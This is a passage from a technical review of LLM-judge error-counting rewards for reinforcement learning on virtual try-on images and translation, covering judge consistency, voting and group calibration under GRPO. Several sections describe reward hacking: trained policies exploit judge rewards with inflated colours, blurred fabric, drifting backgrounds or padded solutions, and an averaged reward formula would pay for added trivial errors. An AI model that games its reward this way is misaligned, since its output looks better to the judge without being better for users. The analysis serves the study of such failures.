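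The policy did learn something from the explicit reward. On flat pictures, GPT-5's rating of garment transfer rose from 0.793 to 0.846, while its rating of lighting fell from 0.760 to 0.709. Both ratings moved in the same directions on non-flat pictures. An entirely random reward would be unlikely to produce the same pattern twice, although both results come from the same trained policy.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may share biases, so Ikezogwo and colleagues repeated the non-flat evaluation with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a judge from another developer. The weighted error count was 7.11 before training, 5.91 with the rubric, 5.55 with the direct score and 5.38 with implicit counting. These trained policies rank in the same order as before, but the table omits explicit counting, the reward for which a second judge would be most useful. The text mentions four trained policies and a best score of 5.09, which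 matches none of the three in the table. The fourth policy might be the explicit one or a version of the implicit one, and either way it would have beaten the implicit policy in the table.

### Mostly dresses

The averages also depend heavily on dresses. Ikezogwo and colleagues describe each set of 350 pairs as 79 tops, 122 lower-body garments and 149 dresses, so dresses should count for 43% of the average. But the published averages can be reproduced from the results for each garment type only if dresses count for about 93%, tops for 5% and lower-body garments for 2%. The last row of this table shows the non-flat averages recalculated with the stated numbers of garments.

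| Non-flat pictures | Before | Direct | Rubric | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tops | 5.05 | 4.56 | 4.70 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Lower-body garments | 6.09 | 5.80 | 6.29 | 5.41 | 6.07 |
| Dresses | 5.50 | 5.32 | 5.57 | 5.77 | 5.19 |
| Published average | 5.49 | 5.28 | 5.53 | 5.72 | 5.20 |
| Average with stated numbers | 5.60 | 5.32 | 5.62 | 5.47 | 5.47 |

With the stated numbers, explicit and implicit counting tie, and the direct score beats both. Explicit counting did better than implicit counting on tops, much better on lower-body garments, and worse only on dresses.

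The flat results are more robust. Implicit counting beat explicit counting on all three types of garment. The recalculated averages are 5.02 for implicit counting, 5.20 for the direct score and 5.83 for explicit counting.

It's possible that the test set really did consist mostly of dresses and that the stated numbers are wrong. In that case, the non-flat results come from only about seven pairs for lower-body garments and about 19 for tops, too few to show much. The result for dresses would then be the one to trust. Implicit counting clearly does better there, but the experiment would show this mainly for dresses, not for clothing in general.

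### The dress without sleeves

Ikezogwo and colleagues blame the failure of explicit counting on inconsistent error lists. Their main example is a brown dress in sheer tulle, with long sleeves and a high neckline. This table shows five of the eight images in a training group, labelled in order of their explicit reward. The advantages come from the rewards of all eight, without the rescaling that the researchers apply first.

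| Image | Errors listed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.000 | +1.29 |
| B | 2 | 0.874 | +0.95 |
| F | 11 | 0.308 | −0.57 |
| G | 15 | 0.057 | −1.25 |
| H | 17 | 0.000 | −1.41 |

Image A is missing the sleeves, but the judge listed no errors for it. Image B has the sleeves, but the judge listed a flattened skirt and a visible seam at the waist. The worse image got the higher reward, which is a rank inversion. The researchers considered Image F one of the best in the group, but the judge listed 11 errors and the policy learned to avoid images like it. Group calibration, their rescaling step, can't correct these rankings because it keeps the images in the same order.

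The implicit judge did much better on the same dress. It gave four images with sleeves rewards of 0.679 to 0.852 and four without sleeves 0.199 to 0.371, and it consistently noted that the sleeves were missing. These rewards appear to be calibrated, because they are centred on 0.525, exactly where calibration puts the middle of a group. The gap between the two sets was therefore probably smaller in the judge's original scores. The explicit rewards can't be calibrated, because they include a 0, which calibration never produces. It is still fair to compare how the two judges order the images, but not the size of the gaps between their rewards.

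The rubric judge made a different mistake. It gave its two highest rewards, 0.855 and 0.842, to images with a misplaced neckline and wrong details on the chest, while a better image got 0.329. One explanation the researchers give is that the verdicts are all-or-nothing, so an image with a slightly misplaced neckline and an image with no sleeves can each fail one criterion and lose the same number of points. They also attribute the mistake partly to 19 generic checks, for problems such as duplicated limbs, but that explanation is weaker. Every image passed these checks, so they can't change the images' order, and any points they add disappear when GRPO subtracts the mean.

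### How much the lists varied

One dress could be an unlucky case, so Ikezogwo and colleagues also counted the errors the judge listed for 216 images around step 40 of each training run.

| Errors listed per image | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Images with no errors | 24.5% | 0% |
| Mean | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 90th percentile | 15 | 6 |
| Maximum | 26 | 10 |

The explicit judge's counts vary far more. Some of that variation could be real, because the two columns describe images from different policies and the explicit policy may have produced a wider range of quality. Separating real differences from the judge's inconsistency would require running it on the same images several times, and the researchers report no such test. Still, the judge found no errors in a quarter of the images and more than 20 in others. That range is hard to explain by quality alone, especially since the supposedly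 flawless images included the sleeveless dress.

The implicit column is surprising because the same judge model produced these lists. Writing errors down doesn't seem to make the judge erratic by itself. The implicit prompt has the judge give its five scores before the errors, and the judge listed about one error per axis, so it may have been adding a brief reason for each score. Such lists are steadier but may contain less information, since an image with a count of 5 could have five tiny flaws or one missing sleeve and four tiny flaws. Nobody has trained a policy on a reward calculated from these steadier lists, which would test whether the problem is the list or the prompt.

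The researchers think the explicit judge sometimes listed the same error twice under different names. For instance, it could list a single halo around a sleeve as both "halo at sleeve" and "white edge on arm". An implicit judge can also describe an error inconsistently, but its wording has no direct effect on the reward.

### An average instead of a sum

The appendix gives a different formula for the explicit reward, and the difference could change what the experiment means. Instead of adding up the weights on an axis, it takes their average. The reward is then

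R = 1 − (m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄ + m₅) / 5

where mₐ is the average weight of the errors on axis a, or presumably 0 if there are none.

Averaging is a problem because the average can go down when the judge finds more errors. The table shows the case where all the errors are on one axis and the other four have none.

| Errors on the axis | Sum of weights | Average weight | Reward using the average |
|---|---|---|---|
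| One of weight 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Ten of weight 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| One of weight 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One of weight 1 and nine of weight 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.96 |

A dress with no sleeves would get a reward of 0.80. If it also had nine small flaws on the same axis, the average weight would fall from 1.0 to 0.19 and the reward would rise to 0.96. A policy could therefore get a higher reward by adding trivial errors to a serious one. Ten small flaws would also lower the reward no more than one small flaw.

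If the training code used this formula, explicit counting could have failed even with a perfectly consistent judge. The explanation about duplicate labels would also be less convincing, because if the judge lists the same missing sleeve three times, each with a weight of 1, the sum triples but the average stays the same.

The formula may be a mistake in the paper, though. The main text describes a weighted total, and the dress example fits a count much better than an average. Image B lost 0.126 for 2 errors, F lost 0.692 for 11 and G lost 0.943 for 15, which is 0.063 per error in each case. At that rate, an image reaches zero at about 16 errors, which fits H's reward of 0 for 17. For the average to give H a reward of 0, every axis would need errors and all 17 errors would need a weight of 1. The appendix also cites the equation for the evaluation metric, whose scores are around 5 or 6, but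 an average of weights between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1.

But the reward may also have ignored severity, since it falls by a constant 0.063 per error. With a weighted sum, the rewards for images B, F and G would fall by the same amount per error only if their errors had the same average weight. The prompt requires a weight for every error, but these rewards seem to depend only on the number of errors.

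In that case, the judge's failure to list the missing sleeves is only part of the reason for the rank inversion. If the judge had listed them as one error, image A's reward would have dropped from 1.000 to 0.937, still above B's 0.874. A formula that subtracts as much for a visible seam as for two missing sleeves would rank these images wrongly even if A's list were complete. A weighted sum would subtract about 1 point from A for the missing sleeves and probably much less from B for its two flaws.

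So the cause of the failure depends on which formula the code used. If it averaged the weights, the reward encouraged extra errors. If it counted errors without weights, a missing sleeve got the same penalty as a loose thread. The experiment tests the design in the main text only if the code added up the weights, in which case inconsistent lists are the most likely cause. The example suggests an unweighted count, but it is a single group, and other groups might differ.

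The inconsistency is probably real whichever formula is used. An empty list earns a perfect reward under all three formulas, so image A would have ranked first anyway, because the judge did not notice the missing sleeves. It is unclear how much of the damage came from such omissions and how much from the formula. Recalculating the rewards from the saved lists with a proper weighted sum would show how often the order of images changes, without new judge calls. Showing that the corrected reward trains a better policy would take another training run.

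### What the policies learned to exploit

Each reward also led to its own kind of flaw, according to the researchers' inspection of the images. They did not count how often these flaws occurred.

| Reward | Typical flaw |
|---|---|
| Direct score | Stronger colours and contrast than the real garment has |
| Rubric | Blurred fabric and faded patterns |
| Explicit error counting | No single style, with unstable training |
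| Implicit error counting | A background that drifts towards the one in the garment picture |

Reward hacking would explain the first two. A vivid image can look better overall even if the colour is wrong, and a smooth surface gives the judge fewer details to mark as wrong. The explicit policy seems to have been optimising a reward that changed between nearly identical images.

The implicit policy's changes to the background are harder to explain, since the judge scores the background under source integrity. One reason may be that scores on this axis varied the least within a group, with a standard deviation of 0.060 to 0.074, compared with 0.102 to 0.170 for garment transfer. When the reward averages the five axes, the axis with the smallest differences has the least influence on which image gets the highest reward. Background errors were also less common on this axis than errors in the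 person's pose or limbs, such as an arm that had moved to suit a long sleeve. They made up 25% of the error labels, compared with about 38% for pose and limbs.

Some results got worse with more training. On flat pictures, the implicit policy's weighted error count fell from 6.02 to 4.80 by step 40, then rose to 5.31 by step 60, losing about two fifths of its improvement. The rubric policy's count reached 5.06 and then rose to 5.60. In the earlier cases, a penalty for drifting from the original model seemed to limit this kind of worsening. It is unclear whether the try-on policies had such a penalty, because the list of training settings includes one but the text says there was none.

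Ikezogwo and colleagues present the implicit reward as more stable because its average kept rising slightly, by 0.018 over 60 steps, while the explicit reward fell early on. These curves are weak evidence of image quality, because calibration gives the middle of every group a reward of 0.525 whether the images are good or bad, so the average can barely move as the policy improves. The judge's scores for the separate axes are more informative, and they peaked around step 40. By step 60, realism was back at its starting level and lighting was slightly below its own.

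The rubric policy's decline was more obvious. The judge marked 11% of criteria as failed at the start, 3% at step 40 and 15% at step 60. The researchers interpret this as the judge changing its verdicts on images of similar quality. But the weighted error count also got worse between steps 40 and 60, so at least part of the change probably reflects worse images.

### The small lead over a direct score

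Telling the judge to count errors may have worked slightly better than asking for a direct score. Implicit counting led by 0.06 points on flat pictures and 0.08 on non-flat ones, or between 1% and 2%. Individual image scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 to 1.7. If all 2,800 images in each test were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.04, so the leads are only one to two standard errors. That standard error leaves out chance differences between training runs, and there seems to have been only one run per reward.

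Other choices in the experiment had larger effects. When the researchers trained on all 12 images in each group instead of selecting eight, the implicit policy's weighted error count fell from 5.31 to 4.80 on flat pictures, though it rose slightly on non-flat ones. That drop is about eight times the policy's lead over the direct score.

Part of the lead may also come from calibration. The direct score doesn't seem to have been calibrated, since its average reward during training was around 0.8. Without calibration, implicit counting scored 5.26 on non-flat pictures, only 0.025 points better than the direct score.

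Two standard collections of try-on photos, VITON-HD and DressCode, allow a check that doesn't rely on a language model to evaluate the images. Both include real photos of people wearing the garment, and the researchers measured similarity to these photos in four ways on each collection, for eight comparisons in total. Implicit counting beat the direct score on five and lost on three. It also matched or beat six existing try-on models on six of the eight. This test doesn't include explicit counting either.

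The direct prompt already listed sleeve length, pattern, halos and the other main types of error for the judge to consider. The experiment therefore compares two fairly detailed prompts, and a vaguer request for a quality score might have worked less well. Both rewards need one judge call per image, so implicit counting takes about as much compute as direct scoring, apart from the short list of errors the judge writes. A developer who already has a good list of error types can try it with little extra work or compute.

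### No human ratings of the trained policies

The ranking of the rewards depends mostly on language models' judgments, because nobody asked people which policy's images they preferred. The paper's only human study tested the evaluation metric, using 25 sets of images from the model before reinforcement learning.

Those judgments can be right on average but badly wrong about a particular model. *OpenVTON-Bench* (2026) compares a judge's average scores with people's for nine try-on models on five qualities, each rated from 1 to 5. Half of the 45 differences were about 0.2 points or less, but the judge overrated one model, UNO, by 0.9 to 1.4 points on four of the five qualities. A policy trained on one judge's scores could be overrated in the same way, particularly by another judge from the same family. Even a modest bias could reverse the small leads over the direct score, but it would less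 easily explain the gap between implicit and explicit counting on flat pictures.

Larger collections of human ratings now exist. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) introduces one, along with a model that predicts people's ratings without a photo of the correct result. Scoring the five policies with such a model would be cheaper than a new human study but less convincing.

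Human judgments can also serve as the reward. In *VTON-VLLM*, Wan, Chen and colleagues trained a vision-language model on people's assessments of try-on images. Ikezogwo and colleagues didn't compare their rewards with this model because it requires training a separate judge. The reward in *Oxygen-TryOn* (2026) combines a judge trained on about 100,000 human comparisons with a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which uses a rubric. *TryOnReward* (2026) learns from human preferences about the garment, the person's identity and the overall image quality. Implicit counting doesn't require collecting these judgments, but it may produce a worse policy than a reward that learns from them.

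Another reason to doubt that explicit counting would fail in the same way on language is that a translation judge can mark the exact words that are wrong. If it lists one mistranslated word twice, the two error spans overlap and a program can merge them. The try-on judge describes each error in a few words of its own and doesn't record where the error is in the image, so a program can't easily tell whether two descriptions refer to the same flaw. Marking spans would not help with errors the judge misses, such as the sleeves on the tulle dress.

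## Making error lists more consistent

A judge can miss an error, invent one, or list the same one twice. Developers who want to keep an explicit reward can try to repair the error list before they apply the formula. The four repairs below have mostly been tried in evaluation, and only repeated judging has been tested directly in training.

### How much judges vary

Most studies of judges' consistency have the judge repeat a single verdict, not an error list. In *Rating Roulette*, three judges each decided three times whether summaries were consistent with their source documents. The study measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3, just below the usual threshold of 0.8. On MT-Bench conversations, alpha ranged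 from 0.27 to 0.56. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time with random sampling on, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time.

Listing errors gives a judge more chances to make mistakes. For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark errors in 225 machine-translated test items in nine languages. GPT-5.2 found 44% of the marked errors, xCOMET-XXL found 32%, and three other language models found 8% to 17%. Judging by its scores, roughly a quarter of GPT-5.2's marks matched no human mark. Only one translator worked on each language, so some mismatches are probably differences of opinion.

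The toy judge from the first section, which finds each error with probability 0.7, is therefore optimistic for translation. A judge that finds each error with probability 0.44 would miss all three errors in the museum sentence more than one time in six, compared with one time in 37 for the toy judge.

### A shared list for the whole group

Ikezogwo and colleagues calculated the weighted error counts in their try-on tests with a method called Cascaded Error Counting, which is meant to stop a judge from using different labels for different images. It builds one pool of errors for all the images of the same person and garment:

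1. The judge looks at a block of images together and lists the errors in each, marking them as major or minor.
2. A program standardizes the labels, for example by changing "bleed" to "leak", and merges identical ones into a pool. If their severities differ, it keeps the higher one.
3. The judge re-examines the same images with the pool and its earlier lists in the prompt. It adds errors it missed and switches to the pool's wording where it had described the same error differently.
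4. The judge checks each later block once against the pool, adding new errors to the pool if necessary.
5. A program adds 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one.

In an optional second pass, the judge rechecks every block against the finished pool, and the program keeps the errors from both passes. Without this pass, the order of the images matters, because the judge never checks the first block for an error it noticed only in the last one.

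The pool could have prevented the missing-sleeves inversion. Once the judge detects missing sleeves in any image in the block, it has to consider that label for the others too. If four responses share an error and the judge detects it 70% of the time in each, the pool omits it less than 1% of the time. The judge still has to recognize the error when it checks the responses again, and the pool helps less with errors that appear in only one response.

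The pool is in effect a rubric of pitfalls written after seeing the responses, so its pitfalls can be more specific than those in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics. But pooling can also spread false alarms from one response to others, which does harm if the judge marks them in only some of the responses.

Ikezogwo and colleagues had human annotators rank eight images in each of 25 cases. Cascaded Error Counting picked the annotators' favourite 60% of the time, compared with 30% for both the direct score and the rubric, and 12.5% expected by chance.

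With 25 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% runs from about 41% to 77%. The published figures may also be rounded, since 30% of 25 is 7.5 cases. A bigger limitation is that the study doesn't include a plain error list, so it can't show how much the pool helped. The judge saw several images side by side for Cascaded Error Counting but only one at a time for the direct score, which could explain part of the difference.

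Ikezogwo and colleagues used the method only for evaluation, but it might also be practical in training. With blocks of four, a group of 12 images would need four judge calls, or seven with the second pass, instead of the 12 needed to judge each image separately. Each call is longer, though, and the calls must run in sequence because each depends on the pool from the previous one.

The same procedure could work on language. A judge could pool the errors it finds in eight answers to one question, then check every answer for each error. This would be most useful when the answers tend to contain the same mistakes, as translations of one difficult sentence often do.

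### Testing an error by correcting it

*MQM-APE* removes false alarms from translation judges by checking whether each error matters. The judge first lists errors as usual. The same model then corrects each error in a separate copy of the translation. It compares each corrected copy with the original twice, to reduce the effect of the order in which it reads them. If the correction doesn't improve the translation, the method drops the error. It then applies the usual MQM weights to the remaining errors to calculate a score.

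The experiments tested this on more than 100,000 translated segments with eight open models, four of which appear in the table. Ranking accuracy measures how often the judge and human annotators agree on which of two translations of the same segment is better, or that the two are tied. GRPO relies on similar comparisons, because each group consists of translations of the same source.

| Judge | Ranking accuracy before | After | Marked text that humans also marked, before | After |
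|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.5% | 51.0% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.8% | 53.3% | 16.2% | 17.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 53.1% | 54.2% | 9.9% | 10.3% |
| Tower 13B | 52.1% | 52.3% | 21.2% | 21.4% |

Ranking accuracy improved for all eight models, but by at most 1.5 points. Deleting errors at random lowered accuracy, so shorter lists alone don't explain the improvement. On translations into four Indian languages, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 14.4 points, and the judge that gained the most had started at only 23%.

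Even after filtering, human annotators had not marked at least 78% of the text that each judge marked. One reason may be that the comparison is lenient. It often rates the corrected version higher when CometKiwi, a learned translation metric, does not. An invented error can also stay on the list if the model, when asked to fix it, repairs a real error nearby and so improves the translation. The researchers suspect something similar happened with Tower 13B, which sometimes corrected several major errors at once.

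Most of the errors that the method drops are minor, so it may have little effect on a reward with standard MQM weights. The method also can't add errors that the judge missed. This is a serious problem for a reward, because an empty list gets a perfect score and skips the later steps.

The corrections and comparisons increase the number of generated tokens to about 3.3 times the original. Using CometKiwi for the comparison saves some of these tokens and works about as well. In training, however, the policy might learn to exploit CometKiwi, as it did with MetricX.

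It is less clear how to apply the test elsewhere. Correcting a false date in a biography requires the right date, and a judge that already has it might not need the test. To correct a sleeve in a try-on image, the model would have to repaint it.

### Choosing criteria for each case

A judge that looks for every possible type of error finds more real errors but also reports more false ones. *Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen et al., 2026) therefore chooses which MQM error types to show the judge for each translation. One small trained classifier decides whether the translation needs checking. Another selects up to three broad categories, such as accuracy or terminology. The judge starts with a short list of specific error types from those categories, and further classifiers decide whether it should try again with a longer list.

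These are the results for Chinese-English with Qwen3-8B as the judge. Precision is the share of words marked by the judge that human annotators also marked. Recall is the share of human-marked words that the judge also marked, and F1 combines the two.

| Error types shown to the judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 53.6% | 27.2% |
| Short list every time | 14.8% | 65.6% | 24.2% |
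| Full list every time | 10.9% | 76.5% | 19.1% |
| Chosen by the judge itself | 21.0% | 51.6% | 29.9% |
| Chosen by trained classifiers | 22.3% | 69.8% | 33.8% |

Giving the judge the same amount of detail every time was worse than giving it no list. In one example, a translation from Chinese turned "Chinese and Western" culture into the culture of "the Midwest". Human annotators marked nine words in it. With no list, the judge marked one of them. With the full list, it marked all nine and 20 others, which is most of the sentence. With a medium-length list, it marked eight words, seven of them correctly.

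The trained version also raised F1 on English-German from 21.1% to 32.9%. But the classifiers learn from human-marked errors, which may not exist for a new task. The judge can choose its own error types without such data, though this had almost no effect on English-German.

The method's first classifier would cause trouble in training because it lets 6.5% of flawed Chinese-English translations through unchecked. That rate is low for evaluation, but in training each of these translations would get a perfect reward. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, a group of eight flawed translations has a 42% chance of containing at least one that gets a perfect reward.

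The other problem is that the classifiers read the translation as well as the source, so two translations in the same group can be judged against different lists of error types. The judge would probably mark more errors in the one with the longer list, even if it were no worse. A developer could avoid this by choosing the error types once per source sentence and using them for the whole group. Xu and colleagues did not test this, and they measured accuracy against human marks, not whether the judge would mark the same errors again.

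### Reading the output more than once

The simplest fix is to run the judge twice and merge the two error lists. In the toy example, the judge finds each error 70% of the time, so it misses the same error in both runs only 9% of the time, and merging raises detection to 91%. For two responses with three errors each, the chance that the judge finds more errors in one than in the other falls from about 65% to 38%.

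That calculation assumes the judge never invents errors. Suppose each response also has ten harmless passages, and the judge wrongly marks each one 10% of the time. The last column gives the chance that a response with three real errors gets a lower count, and therefore a higher reward, than a response with two.

| Rule for keeping an error | Real errors found | False alarms per response | Unequal counts for equal responses | Worse response wins |
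|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 70% | 1.0 | 77% | 23% |
| Either of two readings | 91% | 1.9 | 79% | 22% |
| Both of two readings | 49% | 0.1 | 70% | 20% |
| At least two of three readings | 78% | 0.3 | 67% | 13% |

Merging two readings no longer makes the counts more consistent, because the extra false alarms cancel the benefit. Requiring both readings to agree removes most false alarms but misses half the real errors. Keeping the errors that appear in at least two of three readings is the most consistent method on both measures, and it finds more real errors than a single reading.

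Real judges seem to gain less from voting than the toy judge does. In *Rating Roulette*, taking the majority of three verdicts on each summary raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run. Turning off random sampling, which makes the verdict repeatable without extra computation, lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on error lists in training. The policies solved mathematics problems, and a judge with 70 or 72 billion parameters listed the numbers of the wrong steps in each solution. The judge's prompt included an instruction not to mark a step as wrong just because it relied on an earlier mistake, which should prevent one mistake from counting several times. Each token received 2 points if a program confirmed the final answer and 0 otherwise, minus 1 point if the token was in a wrong step.

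The judge read each solution four times, and the researchers compared several ways of combining the lists. The table gives average scores on six or seven tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Policy | No step marks | One reading | All four agree | At least two of four agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 15.9 | 16.9 | 18.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.3 | 31.1 | 32.3 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-3B | 28.6 | 28.6 | 29.4 | 30.4 |
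| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.5 | 36.8 | 36.3 | 37.0 |

Both forms of voting helped all four policies, while a single reading clearly helped only two. For the largest policy, though, a single reading provided nearly all of the improvement. Keeping every step that any reading had marked was the worst option for Llama-3-1B, at 16.4, as expected if false alarms were the main problem, but it did about as well as the other rules for Qwen2.5-7B.

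Xie and colleagues suggest that small policies need a strict rule and larger ones a more lenient one. The evidence for this is thin, since the policies also differed in their judges and training problems. More readings seemed to help. With Qwen2.5-1.5B and the strictest rule, the average on general reasoning tests rose from 33.2 with two readings to 34.1 with four and 35.0 with eight.

Mathematics is an easier setting than translation or biographies. A program checks the final answer, so mistakes in the error list can't make a wrong solution score higher than a right one. Raising the penalty for wrong steps from 1 point to 5 removed this protection. The policy wrote longer solutions full of simple, correct steps, and its final answers got worse, much as factuality rewards can lead to padding with true but irrelevant claims. The judge also had a reference solution, but removing it barely changed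 the results for Qwen2.5-7B, so voting may still work where no reference exists.

Numbered steps also make voting easy, because a program can tell that two readings both marked step 4. But translation judges may mark the same error with different boundaries. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) generates several complete error lists and chooses the one most similar to the others on average, which avoids having to work out which marks refer to the same error. The chosen list can still lack an error that another list included.

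The main obstacle to repeated judging is the compute it takes. Xie and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem, so reading each one four times meant 64 judge calls per problem. The extra calls don't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time. The LLaMA-3-8B judge that Tiwari tested almost always repeated its score, so a vote would have left its bias in place. Several different models could catch more of these repeated mistakes, since different judges disagree more often than repeated readings by one judge do. But each model would add its own false alarms, so a developer would still need a voting rule.

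## Calibrating scores within a group of responses

A judge will sometimes score a response wrongly even with a better error list. A second kind of remedy leaves the judge unchanged and changes how advantages are computed from its scores. Some of these methods only rescale the scores, while others estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust for it.

### The calibration formula

Ikezogwo and colleagues use group calibration on the rewards for try-on images. It first measures how far each reward is from the middle of its group:

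z = (reward − median) / (1.4826 × MAD + ε)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a reward and the group's median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the rewards follow a bell curve. The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, then turns z into the new reward:

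calibrated reward = 0.05 + 0.95 / (1 + e^(−z))

The result always lies between 0.05 and 1, and a reward at the median becomes 0.525. For example, five responses with rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 have a median of 0.7 and a MAD of 0.1.

| Reward | z | Calibrated reward | Advantage without calibration | Advantage with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.80 | +1.01 | +1.23 |
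| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.68 | +0.65 | +0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.53 | +0.29 | +0.14 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.37 | −0.07 | −0.46 |
| 0.1 | −4.05 | 0.07 | −1.87 | −1.65 |

Without calibration, the last response's very low reward pulls the mean down to 0.62, so the fourth response is almost average and the policy learns almost nothing from it. Calibration reduces the last response's influence on the mean and the spread, so training clearly lowers the probability of the fourth.

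### What it adds to GRPO

The stated purpose of calibration is to stop differences in scale between prompts from disturbing training. But GRPO already removes such differences when it computes advantages.

Most of the calibration formula has no effect under GRPO. Subtracting the median and dividing by the MAD only shifts and stretches the rewards, and GRPO would cancel both changes. It also cancels the floor of 0.05. Only the logistic curve makes a difference, because it widens the gaps near the median relative to the gaps further out.

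Calibration can help when one response is far worse than the rest, as in the translation group where seven outputs had rewards of around 9 and one in the wrong language got −25. Suppose the seven rewards are 11, 10, 9.5, 9, 8.5, 8 and 7. Calibration increases the difference in advantage between the translations with rewards of 10 and 8 from 0.18 to 1.31, while the wrong-language output still gets the lowest advantage, at −1.90. The policy can then learn which of the good translations is better if the judge's two-point differences are real, but if they are noise, calibration amplifies it.

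In a related test on language, *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) corrupted saved reward-model scores in groups of 16 responses while keeping the responses fixed. With ordinary GRPO, the corruption made the divisor about 27 times too large, and the clean responses kept less than 4% of the contrast between their advantages. Replacing the mean with a more robust centre did not help. The clean responses kept more of their contrast only when the method also limited how much credit one response could get, which is roughly what the logistic curve does.

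*MC-GRPO* (2026) uses the median and the MAD to compute the advantage itself, for small groups in which one lucky response can distort the mean. It samples one extra response so that the median is always an actual response, then leaves the median response out of the update. An outlier no longer shrinks the other advantages, but without a logistic curve to limit it, its own advantage can become very large.

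None of these methods changes the order of the responses, so the dress without sleeves from the try-on experiment would still rank first.

### When most of the group is tied

Calibration can also turn very small differences into large ones. With rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.40, the MAD is zero because more than half are identical, so the formula divides by ε alone. If ε is something like 0.000001, both 0.79 and 0.40 fall at the bottom of the logistic curve and get calibrated rewards of practically 0.05. The advantage of the response with 0.79 falls from +0.45 to −1.22. Training then discourages this response as strongly as the worst one, even though its original reward was only 0.01 below the best.

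Error counts produce many such ties because they are whole numbers and often small. Suppose eight translations have MQM penalties of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 5 and 25. The penalty of 0.1 is for a misplaced comma, and the 25 is for a translation too garbled for individual errors to be marked.

| Penalty | Advantage without calibration | Advantage with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (five translations) | +0.46 | +0.77 |
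| 0.1 | +0.45 | −1.29 |
| 5 | −0.15 | −1.29 |
| 25 | −2.59 | −1.29 |

Calibration erases the severity weights here, so a comma error is penalized as much as an unreadable sentence. With the toy judge from the first section, which finds each error 70% of the time, the MAD would be zero in about 35% of groups of eight responses with three errors each.

A larger ε would mostly fix this. If it were 0.05 in the first example, the response with 0.79 would have an advantage of +0.31. The scale could also come from more than one group. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) compresses extreme gaps using the spread of a reward across the whole training batch, which is much less likely to be zero than the spread within one group. The method is meant for tied and skewed rewards.

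### The ablation on try-on images

In an ablation by Ikezogwo and colleagues on non-flat garment pictures, training the implicit policy without group calibration achieved about 80% of the improvement achieved with it. The weighted error count was 5.489 before reinforcement learning, 5.259 after training without calibration and 5.203 after training with it. These results do not support a claim as strong as the one in their abstract, that group calibration is necessary to make error counting a reliable reward.

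The standard deviations were 1.510 and 1.480. The difference of 0.056 is only about 1.4 standard errors, estimated in the same way as for the lead over the direct score.

The comparison with real photos is more favourable to calibration. Three of the four similarity measures were compared on both standard photo collections. Without calibration, the implicit policy did worse than the direct-score policy in all six comparisons, and with calibration it did better in four. These differences were also small, and calibration slightly worsened one of the implicit policy's six results. Calibration may well help a little, but the uncalibrated policy still improved on the starting model.

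The formula predicts a small effect for these groups. In the dress example, the implicit rewards ran from 0.199 to 0.852, which correspond to z values of about −1.7 and 1.7. The logistic curve is nearly straight over that range, so GRPO's normalization cancels most of the curve's effect. Training on the four best and four worst images probably makes such small z values common, because removing the middle of the group leaves few rewards close to the median and makes the MAD large.

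The paper also says that calibration would help explicit error counting less, because the explicit judge's rankings are unreliable. That follows from the formula, but no training run tests it.

### Keeping the order but changing the sign

A response's advantage depends on both the order of the rewards and the gaps between them. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of this from training language models to shop in an online store. Another language model simulated the store, predicting each page and scoring whether the purchase met every requirement. The researchers calibrated these scores with a curve fitted to purchases they had also checked in the real test store. The curve can make two scores equal but never reverses their order.

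In one group of eight attempts, five scored 1.000 and the others scored 0.833, 0.400 and 0.333. Calibration changed the five top scores to 0.756 and the other three to 0.048, 0.031 and 0, respectively. The attempt that had scored 0.833 kept its rank, but its advantage fell from +0.20 to −1.07. Across 240 groups, calibration changed the advantages in 77, and in 31 of those it created no new ties.

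A change of sign can be correct. The curve was fitted to checked purchases, where a score of 0.833 usually meant failure, so a negative advantage was probably right for this attempt. Group calibration has no such outside evidence. When it moves a response from above average to below average, it does so only because of how the other scores in the group are distributed.

Mao and colleagues also trained agents with and without this processing, which includes a step that gives checked groups more weight. They checked a quarter or half of the groups, chosen at random or by how much a check would probably change the advantages. The table shows success rates on 500 tasks.

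| Groups checked | Choice of groups | With calibration and weighting | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Random | 60.4% | 45.0% |
| 25% | Expected change | 62.8% | 63.0% |
| 50% | Random | 53.0% | 61.0% |
| 50% | Expected change | 59.2% | 58.6% |

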